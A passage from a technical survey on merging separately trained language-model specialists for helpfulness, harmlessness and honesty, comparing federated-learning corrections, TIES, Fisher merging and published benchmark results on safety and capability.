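Mixing works well in the two-weight network even with a single merge. If each specialist puts 90% of the weight on its own value, the loss of the equal average falls from 5.0 to 2.3, as an earlier section showed. At 80% it falls to 1.9, and at 60% it is within 0.01 of joint training. With mixing, the specialists start out closer together and their losses have more similar curvatures.

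*Bone Soups* turns this into a method for language models. Each specialist trains by reinforcement learning on a reward that puts weight $\beta$ on one value and divides the rest equally among the others. The researchers chose $\beta$ by trying 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in runs a fifth of the full length and keeping the best.

Mixed training changes which merging coefficients are right. For two values with importance weights $p$ and $1-p$, the first specialist's coefficient is

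$$c_1=\frac{p-(1-\beta)}{2\beta-1},$$

and the second gets $1-c_1$. With $\beta=0.7$, equal importance gives equal coefficients. But if the developer wants 90% helpfulness, the coefficients are 1.5 and −0.5, so the merged model lies beyond the helpfulness specialist instead of between the two. Mixing therefore improves the balanced compromises and makes the extreme ones depend on extrapolation.

The main alignment test used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and prompts from Bai and colleagues. The table gives each method's hypervolume, which here measures how large a region of scores its models cover, so higher is better.

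| Trade-off | Separate specialists, weight average | Separate specialists, multi-objective decoding | *Bone Soups* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and general preference, in summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

For helpfulness and harmlessness, the method's models also followed the requested weights more reliably, scoring 1.00, compared with 0.84 for the average of separate specialists. In a question-answering task with the smaller model T5-large, *Bone Soups* came close to joint training on one pair of rewards and did better on two others. In the quadratic theory, the method can't beat a perfectly optimised joint model, so the joint models in this task were probably not fully optimised.

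Mixing may not account for all of the improvement. After merging, *Bone Soups* moves the model a further 10% to 50% along the line away from the starting model, with the distance chosen on validation data. Models further from the start can earn higher rewards because the scores leave out the KL penalty. The summary results give reason to suspect this, because the hypervolume nearly doubled there even though both rewards judge summary quality. Reward models produced the main scores, GPT-4 judged some of the question answering, and no people rated the replies.

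Even so, this correction suits alignment better than the others. It needs only one training run per value and a single merge, and the developer can still adjust the trade-off afterwards. However, every training run must have access to every reward. That rules it out for teams that can't share their rewards, but it's no obstacle for a single laboratory.

### Tests on preference data

Few studies have directly tested the federated corrections on preference training. The 2025 survey *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* calls federated value alignment "underexplored", and Jiang and colleagues made a similar complaint in November 2026. An early comparison is still the most useful one.

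*OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied several federated algorithms to DPO. In the safety experiment, five clients shared a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. In each of 100 rounds, two of them took ten local training steps each. The base model had seven billion weights and no previous safety training, and it served as the fixed DPO reference. FedAvgM, in the last row of the table, leaves local training unchanged and adds momentum at the merge.

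| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmlessness test | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% | 67.2% | 4.05 |
| One client alone | 31.4% | 74.1% | 4.10 |
| Federated averaging | 39.0% | 75.9% | 4.20 |
| FedProx | 19.2% | 72.4% | 4.12 |
| SCAFFOLD | 44.8% | 75.9% | 4.22 |
| FedAvgM | 42.9% | 77.6% | 4.22 |

The model trained with FedProx refused half as many harmful requests as the one trained with plain federated averaging, and fewer than a client training alone. Ye and colleagues suggest that FedProx's penalty slowed learning. This fits the theory, since pulling clients towards the merged model limits useful changes as well as drift. SCAFFOLD had the highest refusal rate, 5.8 points above federated averaging. The methods scored about the same on the harmlessness test. The scores are all multiples of 1/58, which suggests the test had 58 questions, so even FedProx was only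 two questions behind federated averaging.

A second experiment, with data that emphasised helpfulness, reversed the ranking. Federated averaging had the best chat score (4.52), followed by FedProx (4.46). SCAFFOLD scored 4.16, below a single client's 4.35. SCAFFOLD lost much more chat quality in this experiment than it gained in the first.

The safety experiment can't show whether the corrections resolve conflicts between values, because the researchers divided the data among the clients at random. Each client held the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, so there was little systematic drift to correct. SCAFFOLD's theory also assumes plain gradient steps, but these clients used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Each method has only one result, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

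In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained four clients with different specialities (general instructions, mathematics, code and finance). Federated averaging beat the general client at general chat (4.60 against 4.29) but fell behind the other three clients in their own subjects. In mathematics, for example, it solved 11.1% of the problems, while the specialist solved 15.3%. A drift correction should narrow this kind of gap, but they ran only federated averaging in this experiment.

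Many of the same researchers later used clients who really differed. *FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) divided chatbot preferences by user, giving 747 clients with about 13 comparisons each. Most users preferred longer replies, but by varying amounts. Differences in taste among hundreds of users can largely cancel in the average, as Wang and colleagues' account of drift predicts, but two or three opposed rewards would cancel much less. In the benchmark's multilingual task, which used example answers instead of preferences, federated averaging and FedProx were the two most effective methods, but no method did best in every language.

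A proper test would give each client one reward and compare uncorrected merging, each correction, and joint training after the same number of training steps. It would also need to compare helpfulness at equal harmlessness. Otherwise, a correction that only slows training, as FedProx seems to have done, can look like a different balance between values.

| Correction | Resting point in the quadratic theory | Nearest counterpart in alignment | Match | Evidence from preference training |
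|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the merged model (FedProx) | Usually closer to the joint optimum, but never at it | KL penalty with a fixed reference | Partial | Ye and colleagues: half as many refusals as federated averaging; clients did not have separate values |
| Pull towards a moving reference | Like FedProx in short rounds, like no correction in long ones | Resetting the KL reference at each merge; WARP's moving average | Close | Jiang and colleagues: resets helped with a server and hurt without one, in a very small model |
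| Other clients' gradients (SCAFFOLD, FedLin) | The joint optimum | Joint training | Exact with one local step | Ye and colleagues: more refusals, but worse chat in a second experiment; clients did not have separate values |
| Prices for disagreement (ADMM, FedDyn) | The joint optimum | The multiplier in Safe RLHF | Same mathematics, different constraint | Untested in these experiments |
| Shared data | Closer to the joint optimum as the shared part grows | Specialists trained on mixed rewards | Exact | *Bone Soups*: hypervolume of 1.24 against 1.06 for helpfulness and harmlessness, partly perhaps from extrapolation |

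## Correcting the merge itself

All the corrections so far change how the specialists train. A developer who has downloaded finished specialists, or already trained them, can change only the merge, which rules out most of the federated remedies. FedProx pulls each client towards the latest merged model, but when there is only one merge, the only shared model before it is the starting one. Tao and colleagues point out that a pull towards the starting model could stop the specialists from learning their tasks. SCAFFOLD's control variates and ADMM's dual variables need several rounds to build up. Tao's team also excluded methods that need more training or extra data, which left four federated rules: FedNova, FedGMA, the coordinate-wise median and clipping. Research on merging has added others, including TIES merging and Fisher merging.

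Having only one round is costly. For convex losses, the worst-case error of a single plain average includes

$$HB^2+(H\zeta^2B^4)^{1/3},$$

up to constant factors, however long the specialists train. $H$ is the largest curvature, $B$ limits the distance from the starting model to the joint optimum, and $\zeta$ measures how strongly the separate gradients pull at that optimum. With $R$ rounds, the first term falls to $HB^2/R$. With one round, a better starting model helps most: halving $B$ cuts the first term by 75% and the second by 60%.

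### One coefficient for each specialist

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, designed FedNova for devices that complete different numbers of steps in the same time. It cancels the hidden weights that unequal training creates, by dividing each task vector by its effective training length. If $S_i$ is the sum of specialist $i$'s learning rates and $\bar S$ is the average of these sums, the merge is

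$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda\,\bar S\sum_i\frac{\tau_i}{S_i}.$$

In the earlier example, the helpfulness specialist trained for 2,000 steps and the harmlessness specialist for 500. FedNova with $\lambda=0.5$ gives them coefficients of 0.31 and 1.25, which restores the balance only if both specialists are still far from their optima. The table extends the earlier calculation for two values with equal curvature.

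| Learning rate × curvature | Actual weights in a plain average | Actual weights with FedNova |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.79 and 0.21 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

In the last row, both specialists have converged, so there is no imbalance to correct, and FedNova creates one. It also doesn't correct for unequal KL penalties or reward scales.

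Clipping looks at the length of the task vector instead of the length of training. Any vector longer than a threshold $\rho$ shrinks to that length:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_i\tau_i\min\Big(1,\frac{\rho}{\|\tau_i\|}\Big).$$

If two vectors have lengths of 24 and 3 and the threshold is 3, the first shrinks to an eighth of its length and the second stays the same. The original method, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), gave good accuracy with thresholds from 0.1 to 1,000. A single merge is probably more sensitive to the threshold, which directly sets how much the specialist with the longer vector contributes.

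The overall coefficient $\lambda$ can matter more than either rule. In the two-weight network from the earlier sections, averaging specialists that had each taken two steps from (0, 0) gave a loss of 2.6 on each value. Adding their full task vectors ($\lambda=1$ instead of 0.5) doubles the merged change and reaches the joint optimum, (0.80, −0.80). But if the specialists train to completion, their task vectors cancel exactly, so changing $\lambda$ has no effect.

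FedNova, clipping and scaling all produce models of the form $\theta_0+\sum_i c_i\tau_i$. With two specialists, a developer could find the same models by searching over $c_1$ and $c_2$ directly. These three methods are more useful with eight specialists, when a full search takes much more computation, although *Model Merging* (2026) describes evolutionary methods that search for good merges automatically. FedNova, clipping and scaling cannot close the curvature gap, because each applies one coefficient to all of a specialist's weights.

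### Rules based on signs and medians

FedGMA reduces changes on which the specialists disagree. Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, introduced it for repeated merging, and Tao's team adapted it to a single merge. For each weight $j$, it calculates an agreement score from the signs of the $T$ specialists' changes:

$$A_j=\Big|\frac1T\sum_i\mathrm{sign}(\tau_{ij})\Big|.$$

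If $A_j$ reaches a threshold, the rule leaves the summed change as it is. Otherwise, it multiplies the change by $A_j$. When four specialists raise a weight and one lowers it, $A_j$ is 0.6.

TIES merging, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, also uses signs but takes account of size:

1. Trim: keep the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
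2. Elect: for each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the changes with the chosen sign, then multiply the result by a scaling coefficient.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle change for each weight. Suppose three specialists change a weight by +0.5, +0.4 and −1.2, and all three changes survive trimming. The mean is −0.10, which FedGMA shrinks to −0.03 because the agreement score is one third. The median is +0.40, in the direction that two of the three specialists agree on. TIES gives −1.20, the change from the specialist that moved the weight furthest.

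### Weighting by curvature

Fisher merging is the only one of these rules that addresses the curvature gap directly. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, average each weight separately:

$$\theta_j=\frac{\sum_i p_iF_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}}{\sum_i p_iF_{ij}},\qquad F_{ij}=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial\log\pi_i(y|x)}{\partial\theta_j}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The Fisher information $F_{ij}$ measures how strongly weight $j$ affects specialist $i$'s output probabilities, averaged over prompts from the specialist's training data and its own replies to them. Replacing $F_{ij}$ with curvature gives the ideal coefficients from the quadratic analysis of a single merge. With these coefficients, fully trained specialists in the two-weight network merge at $x=(9-1)/10=0.8$ and $y=-0.8$, which is the joint optimum.

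The next table compares the rules on that network. Both values have the same loss in every case, and joint training reaches 1.80.

| Rule | Two steps from (0, 0) | Full training from (0.2, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average or median | 2.60 | 5.00 |
| Sum of the task vectors | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| FedGMA | 5.00 | 3.60 |
| TIES, without trimming | 1.98 | 18.00 |
| Fisher merging, with exact curvature | 1.83 | 1.80 |

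FedGMA returns the starting model in both cases because the specialists disagree about both weights. TIES does well after two steps because a steep loss moves a weight quickly, so the specialist whose value depends more on a weight changes it more. The optimiser Adam, which evens out step sizes, would weaken this link. After full training, the size of a change depends only on how far the specialist's optimum was from the start, and TIES picks the wrong specialist for both weights. If training had started at (−0.2, 0.2) instead, TIES would have picked the right ones and had a loss of 2.

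How well Fisher merging works depends on how well it estimates curvature. Matena and Raffel keep only one number per weight, because the full matrix of interactions between weights is too large to store, and they warn that the method may work less well when models are far apart. Computing the estimate takes about as much computation as training on the same number of examples. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids this extra computation by reusing the squared gradients the optimiser had already accumulated. Merging with these gradients worked considerably better than merging with the standard estimate, but performance could suffer when the models were not fully trained. This is a drawback because stopping training early often makes specialists easier to average.

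In a model trained to predict labels, Fisher information matches the curvature of the loss at the optimum, but it may not match the curvature of a value specialist's reward. For example, a weight that affects tone can have high Fisher information even if the harmlessness reward ignores tone. A KL penalty removes this mismatch for a specialist at its optimum, where the curvature of the penalised objective is $\kappa_i$ times the Fisher information. Multiplying each $p_i$ by $\kappa_i$ would also correct for unequal penalties. However, specialists that stay close together have nearly the same Fisher information on the same prompts, so the merged model would be close to a plain average. Fisher merging should help more when each specialist has trained on different prompts.

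Yadav and colleagues compared several merging rules on seven language tasks with T5 models and eight image tasks with ViT models. The table gives average scores. For task arithmetic and TIES merges, the scaling coefficient could be tuned on held-out data.

| Method | T5-base | T5-large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher merging | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
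| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES merging | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Joint training | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |

Fisher merging beat the plain average by 2.5 to 5 points, but tuning one scaling coefficient produced a larger gain. This may be partly because Fisher merging is still an average and had no scaling coefficient. Scaling was also the most important part of TIES. Removing it lowered the score on T5-base by 2.5 points, while removing the choice of sign lowered it by 1.4. Every merge still scored well below joint training.

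Knowing the right signs would close most of that gap. In another experiment, with small add-on modules for 11 language tasks, Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a jointly trained model instead of choosing them by size. The score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the 73.1 from joint training. But a developer who already has the jointly trained model has little reason to merge.

### Tests on image tasks and Llama 2

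Tao and colleagues tested the four federated rules on their eight CLIP image specialists, again in all 247 combinations. The accuracy figures below show how the merge of all eight performed, as a percentage of the specialists' own accuracy. The last two columns show how often each rule beat task arithmetic, first when each specialist was trained with its own best settings and then when all were trained with the same settings.

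| Rule | Average accuracy | House numbers | Traffic signs | Merges improved, separate settings | Merges improved, trained alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 67.3 | 78.6 | 41.0 | – | – |
| FedGMA | 68.6 | 71.2 | 45.0 | 40.5% | 9.7% |
| FedNova | 69.6 | 77.7 | 61.5 | 63.6% | – |
| Median | 74.6 | 56.7 | 67.1 | 67.6% | 5.7% |
| Clipping | 74.8 | 58.5 | 73.9 | 91.5% | 49.4% |

None of these rules matched the 77.3% that came from training all the specialists alike, with no correction.

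Much of the pattern comes from one specialist, the model for reading house numbers. It was trained at ten times the others' learning rate, and its task vector had a length of 23.9, compared with 1.9 to 3.1 for the others. The median and clipping both reduced its influence, which helped most of the other tasks but lowered the score on house numbers by about 20 points. When all the specialists were trained the same way, there was no such outlier. The median and FedGMA then usually made merges slightly worse, and clipping helped only about half the time.

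FedNova's results fit its theory surprisingly well. The two specialists with the shortest training, about 1,000 steps each, gained 20.5 and 4.2 points. The one with about 2,000 steps gained 2.3 points, and the five with about 3,000 steps lost between 0.4 and 3.5 points.

The language experiments merged three published models based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. FedNova could not be used because the necessary training details had not been published. The task vectors had very different lengths: 142.6 for instruction following, 52.6 for mathematics and 5.1 for code. The code model was trained with a low-rank method, which usually makes smaller changes to the weights.

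| Rule, merging all three | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Instruction following (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 58.5 | 25.2 | 70.9 |
| FedGMA | 57.2 | 20.1 | 64.1 |
| Clipping | 62.9 | 20.1 | 66.9 |
| Median | 65.7 | 10.4 | 53.5 |

The median favoured mathematics, which Tao's team attributes to the mathematics task vector being of middle length. No method was consistently best at merging two models. FedGMA raised the code score from 1.2 to 15.9 when merging the code and mathematics models. But when merging the code and instruction models, it lowered the code score from 32.3 to 20.1 and the instruction-following score from 79.8 to 49.6. A likely reason is that FedGMA counts the signs of changes but ignores their sizes, so a tiny opposing change from the code model can erase a large change from the instruction model.

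The choice of rule may matter less for bigger models. Tao and colleagues cite *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) as finding that the differences between merging methods tend to shrink in very large models, such as a 64-billion-parameter version of PaLM-2. They have no theoretical explanation for this.

### When the disagreement is the conflict

Several of these rules come from settings in which disagreement means that something has gone wrong. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, used the median to protect training from machines that crash or send malicious updates. They assume that all the normal machines draw their data from the same source. With $m$ machines, $n$ examples on each and a faulty fraction $\alpha$, the error is at most of order

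$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac1n,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove this for a version with a single round too, if the losses are quadratic and strongly convex. The error vanishes as $n$ grows, because the normal machines are all looking for the same model. More data would not make a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist agree.

*Clip21* (2023) notes that the original clipping method assumes honest clients share one objective and is meant to identify those clients. Similarly, Tenison and colleagues, who proposed FedGMA, argue that patterns that differ between clients are likely to be spurious. That makes sense for a quirk of one hospital's scanner, but not when one specialist has learned to help with a request and the other to refuse it.

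*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that the median can be a poor summary when honest participants disagree. If an odd number of workers alternately hold 1 and −1, the true mean is close to 0, but the median is always 1 or −1. When 20 honest workers with different and unbalanced data trained digit classifiers, plain averaging and clipping both reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4%, mostly because it ignored the rarer digits. The paper's remedy is to average random groups of workers before taking the median, but with two specialists that gives the plain average.

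With three value specialists, the median can exclude one value. If a helpfulness specialist changes a weight by +1 and two specialists for avoiding different harms change it by −1 and −0.9, the median is −0.9, and it would still be −0.9 if the helpfulness specialist changed the weight by +10. With only two specialists, the median equals the mean, so using it doesn't change the merge.

Sign rules become all-or-nothing with two specialists. When both change a parameter, the agreement score is either 1 or 0, so FedGMA cancels every change on which they disagree, while TIES keeps only the larger one. *SimMerge* (2026) writes out a TIES-style rule for two models in which the mixing weight applies only where the signs agree, so a developer can't use it to favor one value where the two conflict. Even if harmlessness had 90% of the mixing weight, the merge would keep only helpfulness's change at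 every parameter where the signs differ and that change is larger.

Clipping keeps both values in the merge, but a long task vector isn't always a mistake. A harmlessness specialist may need one because the starting model had no safety training. If the house-number specialist in Tao and colleagues' experiment had been the harmlessness specialist, clipping would have raised the average score by 7.5 points while removing a quarter of the merged model's harmlessness. None of these experiments merged values, although other studies compare some of the same rules on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

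### Separating shared from conflicting directions

Recent work tries to identify which parts of two task vectors interfere. In *GLOBA*, Liu, Li and Zhou (2026) break each layer's change into pairs of directions, one that the layer responds to in its input and one that it changes in its output. They express all the specialists' changes in a common set of these directions and drop the weakest components. They then classify the remaining components by whether the specialists share input directions, output directions or both.

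Liu's team prove that two changes can't interfere within a layer if their input directions are perpendicular and so are their output directions. In tests on Llama 2 models, adding only such components to another model changed its scores by at most 2.2%. But these components may be safe partly because they do so little. When the researchers added them from an instruction model to a mathematics model, the mathematics model's instruction-following score rose only from 13.0 to 13.4, while the instruction model scored 41.9. Adding every class of component raised the mathematics model's score to 38.6. The proof also covers only one layer at a time, and later layers can mix outputs that started out separate.

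Most of the useful changes in that pair were therefore in the overlap, including the parts where the two models moved in opposite directions. Removing those parts gave scores of 52.2 for mathematics and 30.3 for instruction following. Scaling them to 1.2 times their original strength, the largest value tested, gave 50.0 and 39.1. A rule that removes changes with opposite signs as noise would have discarded much of the instruction-following ability.

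Components that agreed in sign were not always compatible either. Adding only the same-sign overlap from a code model cut the mathematics model's score from 51.6 to 5.4, while adding all the components left it at 43.1. Some components evidently compensate for others, so judging each separately can be misleading.

A plain average halves the harmlessness specialist's changes everywhere, even in directions that the helpfulness specialist left unchanged. With this approach, a developer could keep the harmlessness changes in those directions at full strength and apply the importance weights only where the two specialists' changes overlap. The developer would still have to decide how much each value should count within the overlap, and the best coefficient for each direction depends on curvature. In the two-weight network, the fully trained specialists move both weights in opposite directions,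 so separating the directions solves none of the problem.

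## Tests of merged models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison between merging value specialists and training one model on all the values. The researchers used DPO to train five specialists from each of two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on ten public preference datasets. Three specialists each learned one value (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness), a fourth learned helpfulness and honesty, and a fifth learned helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers merged each set of five using twelve existing methods and one of their own, then compared the results with single models trained on mixtures of the same datasets.

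### Merging compared with mixing the data

The helpfulness score averages eight tests, mostly of mathematics, science and programming. Honesty is the share of 500 answers in which GPT-4 found no hallucination. Harmlessness averages scores on SaladBench, which counts safe replies to harmful prompts, and OR-Bench, which counts how often a model answers harmless requests that look risky. The average gain is the mean of the three percentage improvements over the original model.

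| Method | Llama 3: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | Average gain | Mistral: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8, 53.5, 59.1 | – | 41.7, 62.2, 76.4 | – |
| Best data mixture | 60.4, 55.6, 73.2 | 10.2% | 42.5, 62.1, 78.6 | 1.5% |
| Plain average | 59.6, 57.8, 66.6 | 7.4% | 42.4, 60.6, 77.2 | 0.0% |
| Rewarded soup | 59.9, 57.6, 70.5 | 9.6% | 42.2, 60.7, 77.0 | −0.2% |
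| TSVM | 59.3, 56.2, 78.6 | 13.0% | 43.0, 61.1, 80.9 | 2.5% |
| RESM | 59.6, 58.2, 79.6 | 15.0% | 43.2, 61.5, 82.3 | 3.4% |

TSVM splits each layer's change into directions and makes the specialists' directions perpendicular before adding them. RESM, the paper's own method, also varies the number of directions it keeps in each layer and weights the specialists by their unusually large changes. On each model, four of the thirteen merges beat the best mixture, but only TSVM and RESM did so on both models.

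The plain average performed about as linear mode connectivity predicts. Assuming it weighted the five specialists equally, it scored above their mean on all three values on Llama 3. On Mistral it scored above the mean for helpfulness and honesty, and half a point below it for harmlessness. But one specialist, the Llama 3 model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, did better than the plain average. Its average gain was 9.7%, about the same as the rewarded soup's.

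Most of the gain on Llama 3 comes from OR-Bench. The original model was overcautious and answered only 27% of the harmless requests, while RESM's merge answered 69%. On SaladBench, the merge's safety fell slightly, from 91.2% to 89.9%. The merge is probably a better assistant, but the gain the table counts as harmlessness is largely a gain in helpfulness. With SaladBench as the only measure of harmlessness, the average gains shrink to 3.3% for the plain average, 2.9% for RESM and 2.5% for the best mixture. The plain average then leads the mixture because it scores 2.2 points higher on honesty, a difference of only 11 answers out of 500.

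The mixture's score also seems wrong, because its two published harmlessness results, 92.1 and 50.1, average 71.1, not 73.2. With that correction, its gain is about 9.0%, slightly below the rewarded soup's. The gap between merging and mixing on Llama 3 is therefore smaller than in the headline figures, and which ranks higher depends on how one measures harmlessness.

The conflict between values is easier to see on Mistral. The honesty specialist raised honesty from the original model's 62.2 to 65.2, but every merge scored below 62.2. The specialist for helpfulness and harmlessness, which scored only 50.6 for honesty, probably lowered the merges' scores. The mixtures lost almost no honesty. A developer who cared most about honesty would choose the best mixture over RESM, despite RESM's higher average.

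The balance among the three values may also depend partly on training settings that nobody chose for that purpose. Yang and colleagues tried DPO penalty strengths from 0.1 to 2.0 and kept the best model for each specialist. Under the earlier formula, a fully trained specialist's influence is inversely proportional to its penalty, so in an equal average a specialist trained at 0.1 would have 20 times the influence of one trained at 2.0.

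A second experiment compared a single model trained on three groups of preferences in turn with merges of separately trained models. On Llama 3, the sequentially trained model gained 12.2%, the plain average 9.7% and RESM 14.6%. On Mistral, the gains were 0.4%, 0.5% and 2.8%. Merging may be a reasonable way to add new preferences later without overwriting old ones, although the choice of merging method again mattered more than the decision to merge.

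The RESM paper acknowledges that its method remained worse than data mixing for helpfulness on Llama 3. It suggests that nearly every preference dataset rewards helpfulness to some degree, so the specialists may conflict over different kinds of helpfulness, such as programming and common-sense reasoning. This also means none of the specialists learned only one value.

### A grader and a refuser

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report a much less balanced result in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a model with one billion weights. One copy learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests, including adversarial ones designed to trick the model into answering. The two skills should complement each other, because judging how harmful a request is should help an assistant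 decide when to refuse.

The researchers merged the two models in four ways, each with equal weights. The table omits spherical interpolation, which gave nearly the same results as the plain average. DARE-TIES randomly drops some of the changes, then chooses signs in the style of TIES.

| Model | Grading accuracy | Attacks refused | Grading accuracy, matched data | Attacks refused, matched data |
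|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

The plain average kept 92% of the refusal specialist's resistance to attacks but only 16% of the grading specialist's accuracy. No merged model graded more than 12.9% of the prompts correctly. The merged models answered 73% to 81% of harmless requests, while the original model answered 93%.

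The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so opposing directions can't explain the loss. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, and TIES resolved 73.5% of sign conflicts in favour of the refusal vector's sign. The refusal specialist had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on 9,000. This imbalance is an extreme case of the hidden weights that unequal training creates, and normalising the vectors before merging is an obvious remedy to try.

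Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples to test whether the difference in data had caused the imbalance. The number of large weight changes fell by a factor of about 40, but the merged models remained unbalanced. With plain averaging, grading accuracy fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%. With DARE-TIES, the imbalance reversed, and the model lost most of its refusals while recovering some grading ability. The researchers take this as support for their explanation based on vector size. The DARE-TIES result does support it, but the plain-average result counts against it, because a smaller refusal vector should have left more of the grading ability intact.

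Another possible cause is that the equal weights halved the grading specialist's changes. The original model got only 0.3% right, far below what guessing among four levels would usually give, so it probably seldom replied with a grade at all. Half of the grading vector may be too little to make it do so. Adding half of the grading vector to the original model, without the refusal vector, would test this. If accuracy were still about 12%, interference from refusal would not be the main problem.

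The researchers also switched off attention heads to find which ones each model needed to maintain its performance. The grading specialist needed 76 of 104 heads. Every merged model still relied on 49% to 65% of those heads, yet none could grade well. Checking that the important parts of a specialist survive a merge is therefore weak evidence that its behaviour survives.

This result comes from one pair of specialists in one small model, merged only at equal weights. The researchers did not test whether other coefficients preserve both skills, and they did not merge vectors scaled to the same length. Larger models may also preserve both skills better. Still, the case is a warning for alignment because a developer who measured only refusals would have considered every merge of the original specialists a success.

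### Safe and unsafe source models

Developers often merge a safe general model with an expert that has lost its safety training. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested how much of the unsafe behaviour carries over. They used published models, with Mistral and Llama 3 as the safe models and MAmmoTH, WizardMath and OpenBioLLM as experts in science, mathematics and biology. They measured safety as the percentage of replies to 1,733 harmful prompts that another model judged safe.

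All three merges below use TIES. For the first, the researchers searched for good settings by hand. For the second, an evolutionary algorithm chose the coefficients using only questions from the experts' subjects. The third used the same method but added harmful prompts, with refusals as the correct answers.

| Source models | Safety of each source | Search by hand | Tuned on subject questions | Tuned on subject questions and safety |
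|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9, 48.3 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

Tuning for expertise alone made two of these merges less safe than any of their sources. One used TIES, which does more than average, and the other used LM-Cocktail, which takes a weighted average of the models. The LM-Cocktail merge of the three models scored 62.3 for safety, while the least safe source scored 65.0. A weighted average of the sources' scores could not be that low, so the merge fails Rame and colleagues' condition for linear mode connectivity on safety, even though it still answered science questions well. The models had separate training histories, so this failure is less likely with specialists trained from one common model.

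Adding safety to the tuning data recovered much of the loss with little drop in accuracy. The Llama 3 merge reached a safety score of 96.0, while its accuracy on biology questions rose from 73.2% to 73.6%. A good set of coefficients had existed from the start, but the original search did not select for safety. Likewise, the coefficients of a rewarded soup can protect only the values that the developer measures during the search.

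The tuned Llama 3 merge stayed within two points of its safe source model, so unsafe behaviour does not always spread as readily as the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", suggests. But Hammoud and colleagues warn that federated training of language models could face the same problem at every aggregation, and that safety might deteriorate over successive rounds.

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) obtained better results with a simpler rule in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. Their method, MergeAlign, starts from an untuned Llama 3 and adds two task vectors, one from an expert model and one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a coefficient of 1. The coefficients sum to 2, so the result is not an average.

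| Model | Medical accuracy | Safe replies, medical model | Financial accuracy | Safe replies, financial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 61.4 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 99.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 99.7 |

The merged models had almost all the expertise of one source and all the safety of the other. Lowering the coefficients below 1 made the results worse. This fits the concern that the equal average of the grader and the refuser lost grading ability partly because it halved each specialist's changes.

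Scores on individual tests changed more than the averages did. In finance, the merged model scored 8.8 points higher than the expert on classifying the sentiment of news, but 6.8 points lower on answering questions about company reports. The method also failed on a Qwen 2.5 mathematics model, reducing both its safety and its mathematical ability. On a Qwen 2.5 programming model, it improved safety and did little harm to coding ability.

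Medical multiple-choice questions and harmful requests rarely require incompatible answers, so these results resemble Ilharco and colleagues' success with unrelated image tasks. Cautious models also score better on the safety tests. Thakkar and colleagues give an example of improvement in which the merged model discourages someone from making a walkway slippery, whereas the expert model explained how to do it. The tests don't measure how often the merged model refuses reasonable medical questions, which is where expertise and safety would conflict.

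### When the preferences themselves conflict

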